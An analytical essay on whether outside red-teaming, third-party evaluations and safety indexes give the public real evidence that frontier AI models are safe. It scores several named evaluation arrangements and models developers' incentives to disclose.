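Suppose a developer invites thirty specialists to attack a new model under a confidentiality agreement. They find twelve flaws. The developer delays the release by a month, repairs ten of them, and writes in its system card that thirty outside experts tested the model. The exercise improved a decision, even though the developer had no duty to explain itself to anyone outside, which accountability in Bovens's sense requires. But readers of the system card learn little more than how many experts took part. They don't know that two flaws remain or how serious they are, and the people those flaws might harm had no part in the decision to accept them.

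A developer has its own reasons to find flaws and make better decisions, because failures drive away customers and can lead to lawsuits. It has much less reason to publish bad news or give up some power over a release, so the public usually needs somebody who can insist on those things. Better decisions aren't guaranteed either. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

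The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives a shorter list of purposes, none of which is to give affected people a say. It says outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. The last two help a developer find flaws and make good decisions. Confirmation is partly for the public, as it is meant to build confidence in what the company says.

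Developers present outside work as evidence. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), third-party evaluations "provide additional evidence for claims about critical capabilities and safety mitigations". A company can reasonably keep the results private if it uses outsiders only to find faults, but it owes readers more information if it also cites the outsiders as a reason to believe that its model is safe.

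### The argument against counting participation as evidence

The case against treating this kind of participation as public evidence of safety has four steps:

1. The public cannot see what the outsiders advised, so it cannot check whether the advice changed the developer's decision.
2. The developer selects which findings and advice it reports.
3. A report of participation therefore looks much the same whether or not the developer followed the advice.
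4. A report that looks the same either way gives the public almost no reason to believe that the advice made the model safer.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer followed its advisers' main recommendation. If developers that follow such advice mention their advisers 90 per cent of the time, and those that ignore it mention them 80 per cent of the time, a mention should raise the reader's estimate only to 53 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). A full list of recommendations and responses would be more informative. If developers that followed the advice published one 90 per cent of the time, and the others only 20 per cent, seeing the list would raise the estimate to 82 per cent.

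*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, provides the best evidence of how little the public can see. It covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

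The study counts a company as having no documented response even if it quietly repaired the fault, or announced the repair without saying who had found the problem, so developers did not necessarily ignore the 154 warnings in this category. The share of findings that led to a proportionate response could be anywhere from 14 per cent to nearly all, and readers cannot narrow that range. The study also covers only published findings, and the public knows even less about advice that outsiders gave in confidence.

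Developers can have good reasons to withhold details of the advice they receive. A tester's recommendations about a biology filter, for example, might explain how to get past it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as test questions that lose their value if a developer sees them in advance. But even when secrecy is justified, the public still can't check how the developer responded. These reasons also don't justify withholding everything. OpenAI published how many recommendations its gpt-oss reviewers made and how many it adopted, without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

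The developer's power to select what it reports is harder to measure, because nobody outside knows what it left out. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and classes 68 per cent of them as internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per card. A developer that commissioned ten outside tests and cited only the two most favourable would be close to that average, so its card would not look unusual.

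Keeping advice private may still improve it. If comments will be published, a reviewer may write that a test "could be strengthened" when she thinks it is worthless, and an engineer may not tell her about the test's failures. This is a fair reason to keep conversations private, but a weaker reason to let the developer write the only public summary, since the reviewer could read the summary before publication and attach a note if it misrepresents her.

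Privacy doesn't guarantee candour either. An outsider who discovers misconduct may have to choose between reporting it and keeping her access. When a reader raised this problem, Buck Shlegeris agreed that it was "pretty concerning". He added that Redwood Research was mostly not in that position, because it could manage without official relationships with developers.

Concern for reputation might still make reports from companies that listened to their advisers look different from reports by companies that ignored them. A company that ignored its advisers would hesitate to boast about consulting them if it thought they might complain or an employee might leak the story. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. However, a developer that ignored outside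 experts can still truthfully say that they tested its model, so a complaint or leak would not show that statement to be false.

Reputation has also failed to hold developers to their public promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to reviewers who publicly grade the companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. The companies might have retreated further without the public grades. But the reviewers could compare the old and new commitments because both were published, which isn't possible with confidential advice.

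Defenders of voluntary participation can also point out that advice often works without being binding. METR had no power over Anthropic, but its questions led the company to correct its account of how it had trained a model. OpenAI updated GPT-5's safeguards after outsiders reported weaknesses. If developers usually follow good advice, a reader may reasonably assume that a particular developer did too.

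That assumption may be correct, but it rests on earlier cases in which somebody published both the advice and the response. A new report that contains neither adds almost nothing to the record. The argument therefore holds in a limited form. Invited outsiders may have made a model much safer, but a statement that they took part, with no further detail, is very weak evidence that they made it safer. The evidence is stronger if the developer also publishes something it probably wouldn't have published if it had ignored its advisers, such as the recommendations it rejected and its reasons.

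### Participation-washing

A developer's statement that it involved outsiders can impress people even when it is weak evidence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned of "participation-washing". They distinguish three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people's labour improves a system, sometimes without their knowledge. In participation as consultation, designers ask for people's views. In participation as justice, designers form lasting relationships with communities and share power with them. The danger is that a company uses people's labour and takes credit for including them.

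Red-teaming is mostly participation as work. Testers know they are doing this work and developers usually pay them, so exploitation is less of a worry than with people who label data unknowingly. The bigger risk is that other people mistake testing for approval. A customer who reads that hundreds of outside experts tested a model may assume they supported its release, although nobody asked them about that.

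The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) extends the concern to the whole system of outside assessment. If governments and companies build that system badly, it could neglect the harms that most affect people or "do more to protect AI companies than people". After an accident, for example, a company might cite its assessors to show that it had taken reasonable care, even if they had never examined the part that failed.

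Standards for evaluators can cause the same problem. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, makes compromised work look independent. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares when he left, and now takes money from their father's charity. The father was asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary, and he decides to report favourably. The story is a deliberate caricature, but it shows how several ties can add up to a serious conflict even if a checklist covers them one at a time.

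It is fairer to compare a developer's claims about an exercise with what the exercise could have achieved than to dismiss every invitation to outsiders as participation-washing. If critics treat every invitation as publicity, a developer that invites nobody will escape the criticism that more open companies receive. Outside testing can support a claim such as "testers found twelve flaws and we repaired ten", but not the claim that the public can trust a model because thirty experts tested it.

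### Rowe and Frewer's criteria

*Public Participation Methods: A Framework for Evaluation* (Rowe and Frewer, 2000) proposes nine criteria for judging public participation exercises. Five concern whether the public is likely to accept an exercise as fair, and four concern whether its organisers run it well. The table adapts them into questions that a reader can try to answer from public documents.

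| Criterion | What it requires | Question about an AI safety exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants are a broadly representative sample of the affected public | Did people who bear the risk take part, or someone they chose? |
| Independence | The organisers run the process without bias | Did anyone other than the developer choose the outsiders? |
| Early involvement | The public takes part as soon as value judgements become important | Did the outsiders report before the decision? |
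| Influence | The result has a genuine effect on policy | Can readers compare the advice with what the developer did? |
| Transparency | The public can see what is going on and how the sponsor decides | Can the outsiders publish unwelcome findings without permission? |
| Access to resources | Participants have the information, expertise and time they need | Did the outsiders have the access and time that the task needed? |
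| Task definition | The nature and scope of the task are clear | Do public documents say what the outsiders examined? |
| Structured decision-making | Participants have a suitable way to reach and display a decision | None |
| Cost-effectiveness | The exercise is worth its cost | None |

The last two criteria have no corresponding question because developers seldom publish what an exercise cost or how its participants reached their conclusions. The question on influence is easier to satisfy than the original criterion because it requires only a record of the advice and the response.

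The representativeness criterion should be applied with care, because Rowe and Frewer were writing about the general public. A random sample of citizens would probably find few ways past a biology filter, so a red-team campaign isn't defective for using specialists, though it can't give affected people a say. Its lack of representativeness matters only if the developer claims the campaign was meant to give them a say, or if no other exercise does.

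### Four exercises marked

The marks below are "yes", "partly", "no" and "unclear", where "unclear" means that public documents do not settle the question. The red-team column describes the kind of campaign OpenAI reported for GPT-5. METR's marks are for its embedded work under the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026, and Transluce's are for the terms of its pilot, which was due to start in early December.

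| Question | Typical red-team campaign | gpt-oss review | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear task? | Partly: system cards name the risks but rarely give the full instructions | Yes: reviewers judged how OpenAI estimated the worst an attacker could do | Partly: Anthropic announced broad aims | Yes: Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Enough access and time? | Partly: some campaigns lasted only days, and access varied | Partly: reviewers saw unpublished records but could not repeat the training | Yes: six people have roughly the access of internal risk assessors | Partly: OpenAI selects the models and can refuse requests for more |
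| Before the decision? | Partly: most testing comes before release, but repairs may not | Yes: OpenAI changed its tests and paper before release | Partly: METR is there continuously, but a November finding concerned July's models | Unclear: OpenAI has not tied the pilot to a particular decision |
| Outsiders chosen by someone else? | No: the developer recruits them | No: OpenAI chose all three reviewers | No: Anthropic invited METR | No: OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff |
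| Free to publish? | Unclear: known contracts require approval but may not cover individual testers | Unclear: OpenAI wrote the account of their recommendations | Yes: Anthropic has no veto, and METR can criticise its narrow redactions | Partly: Transluce can publish, but not results on internal-only models |
| Advice and response visible? | Partly: system cards report some fixes | Yes: OpenAI counted all the recommendations and explained its urgent refusals | Partly: METR can publish its criticism, but Anthropic need not answer | Unclear: there are no findings yet |
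| Affected people involved? | No: testers are there for their skills | No: the reviewers were technical experts | No: METR's staff do not represent the public | No: the same is true of Transluce's staff |

Much other outside testing would get about the same mark for access as a typical campaign. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time. They note that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice, so a reader can't judge access by the legal standard instead.

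Adding up the marks would be misleading because the questions matter for different purposes. A developer that wants to find flaws needs testers with enough access and time, but doesn't need to let them publish. Publication and a visible response matter most to a reader deciding whether to believe the developer. The gpt-oss review did best on the response, and METR's arrangement did best on publication. Neither developer has combined the two, though Anthropic could do so by publishing a numbered list of METR's recommendations with its reply to each.

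Some marks depend on which documents a reader uses. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic gave the company a right to redact any non-public information, so it would get only "partly" for publication. Transluce's marks could improve once it reports. A reader should therefore apply the test to a particular exercise and date, not to an organisation's general reputation.

The developer does not have to answer to a public body for its response in any of the four cases, so the test leaves out that criterion. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can hear from Transluce and has real power over releases, but its directors are responsible for the organisation under assessment.

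### Assurance levels and access

Brundage and colleagues propose a different yardstick, which grades how far readers can rely on an audit. Their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, depend largely on how much the auditors have to take on trust:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, that relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues considered it the peak of practice in January 2026, and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
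- AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the company's systems and procedures more fully.
- AAL-4 involves continuous verification and can rule out significant deception by the company.

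Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. By their descriptions of the levels, the gpt-oss review probably reaches AAL-1 at most, because the reviewers depended on OpenAI's experiments. METR's embedded work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, because the team can talk to staff and use internal tools.

The levels help readers judge how easily a developer could mislead its assessors, which the seven-question test treats only briefly. But a high level doesn't oblige the developer to act on the findings. An AAL-4 audit could establish that a company's monitoring was inadequate, and the company could still release its next model unchanged. Readers therefore need to know both the level of the audit and how the developer responded.

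Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This is a useful check on older reports, whose reassuring conclusions may no longer apply if the company has since replaced the model or rewritten the monitoring software that was assessed.

Even excellent access does not guarantee a useful assessment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure that evaluators' new access to companies produces useful results. For the public to learn something from that access, an assessor has to examine the systems where a failure would matter, use a method that could have produced an unfavourable result, and publish enough for readers to understand how she reached her conclusion. A developer that announces "employee-like access" has helped with the first task and may have done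 nothing about the other two, so the table marks access and publication separately.

### Public indexes

Indexes let readers compare developers without reading hundreds of pages of system cards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using a scale from A+ to F. The table gives the overall grades and those for the three areas most relevant to outside testing and accountability.

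| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI led in risk assessment, and the Future of Life Institute credits its broad set of tests and its "diverse engagement with external testing". The lead was small, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade. In governance and accountability, OpenAI got a C and Anthropic a B. A developer can therefore do better at involving outsiders than at accountability. Its overall grade doesn't show that difference, so the grades for separate areas are a better starting point for readers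 interested in outside testing.

Shlegeris classes this index among assessments whose conclusions don't rely on undisclosed company facts, so readers can in principle check the grades. But its reviewers can't see how developers behave in private, so they may give a company credit for inviting many outsiders without knowing whether it listened to them.

Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks have a similar limit, because the scores are based on written commitments. The researchers conclude that current frameworks may work better for improving a company's internal risk management than for holding it accountable to outsiders. Much outside participation can likewise help a developer manage risk without giving anyone else enough information to judge the result.

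Belfer's method comes closer to measuring what happens after a finding because it looks for a documented repair or restriction. Belfer found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. A regular index built this way, with a separate result for each developer, would reward companies for publicly closing cases. It could also tempt them to present minor changes as responses, so someone would have to check that the changes worked.

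### Marking down a developer for silence

All these yardsticks are hard to apply to companies that disclose very little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. For 813 releases, the researchers found no safety disclosure. The companies may have tested many of these models privately, so the figures are a better measure of openness than of safety.

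An assessor who scores such companies still has to choose between making her best guess and assuming the worst. A small invented example shows the drawbacks of each.

Suppose ten developers have true safety scores from 1 to 10, and each would lose two points by disclosing its practices, because competitors would learn from them. Before anyone discloses, the assessor's best guess for each developer is the average, 5.5. The developers that score 8, 9 and 10 gain by disclosing, since even the one that scores 8 ends up with 6. The average among the developers that haven't disclosed then falls to 4, so the developer that scores 7 discloses too. That lowers the average to 3.5, and the developer that scores 6 also discloses.

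The process stops there because the best of the five silent developers would gain nothing by disclosing. It would end up with a 3, which is also the average score of the five. The assessor gives all five a 3, which is right on average but too high for the developer that scores 1 and too low for the one that scores 5.

If the assessor instead announces that every silent developer will receive a 1, the developers that score 4 and 5 also disclose, and the public learns the true scores of seven developers instead of five. But the three that remain silent average 2, so she knowingly underrates them as a group. Those that score 2 and 3 can truthfully tell their employees and customers that her score is too low. Shlegeris thinks this makes it easier for companies to discredit an assessor, probably most of all among people with inside information. He still thinks it is plausible that assessors should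 try to get people to accept scores that assume the worst.

The dilemma arises because disclosure has drawbacks for developers. If it had none, all but the worst of these ten developers would disclose even under the best-guess policy. Assessors can therefore be stricter about information that is easy and safe to publish. A developer reveals no dangerous method or valuable secret by stating how many recommendations it received, how many it adopted, when the outside participants reported and whether they were free to publish. If it withholds those facts without giving a reason, a low mark for openness is fair.

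An assessor who can't see the details of a jailbreak or a training method should record "unclear" instead of treating their absence as a failure. How to use that rating depends on the decision. A researcher estimating the average risk across the industry should use her best guess, because assuming the worst about every company that withholds details would bias the estimate. A hospital choosing between two models doesn't have to give either developer the benefit of the doubt, and can reasonably ask for the missing information before it signs a contract.
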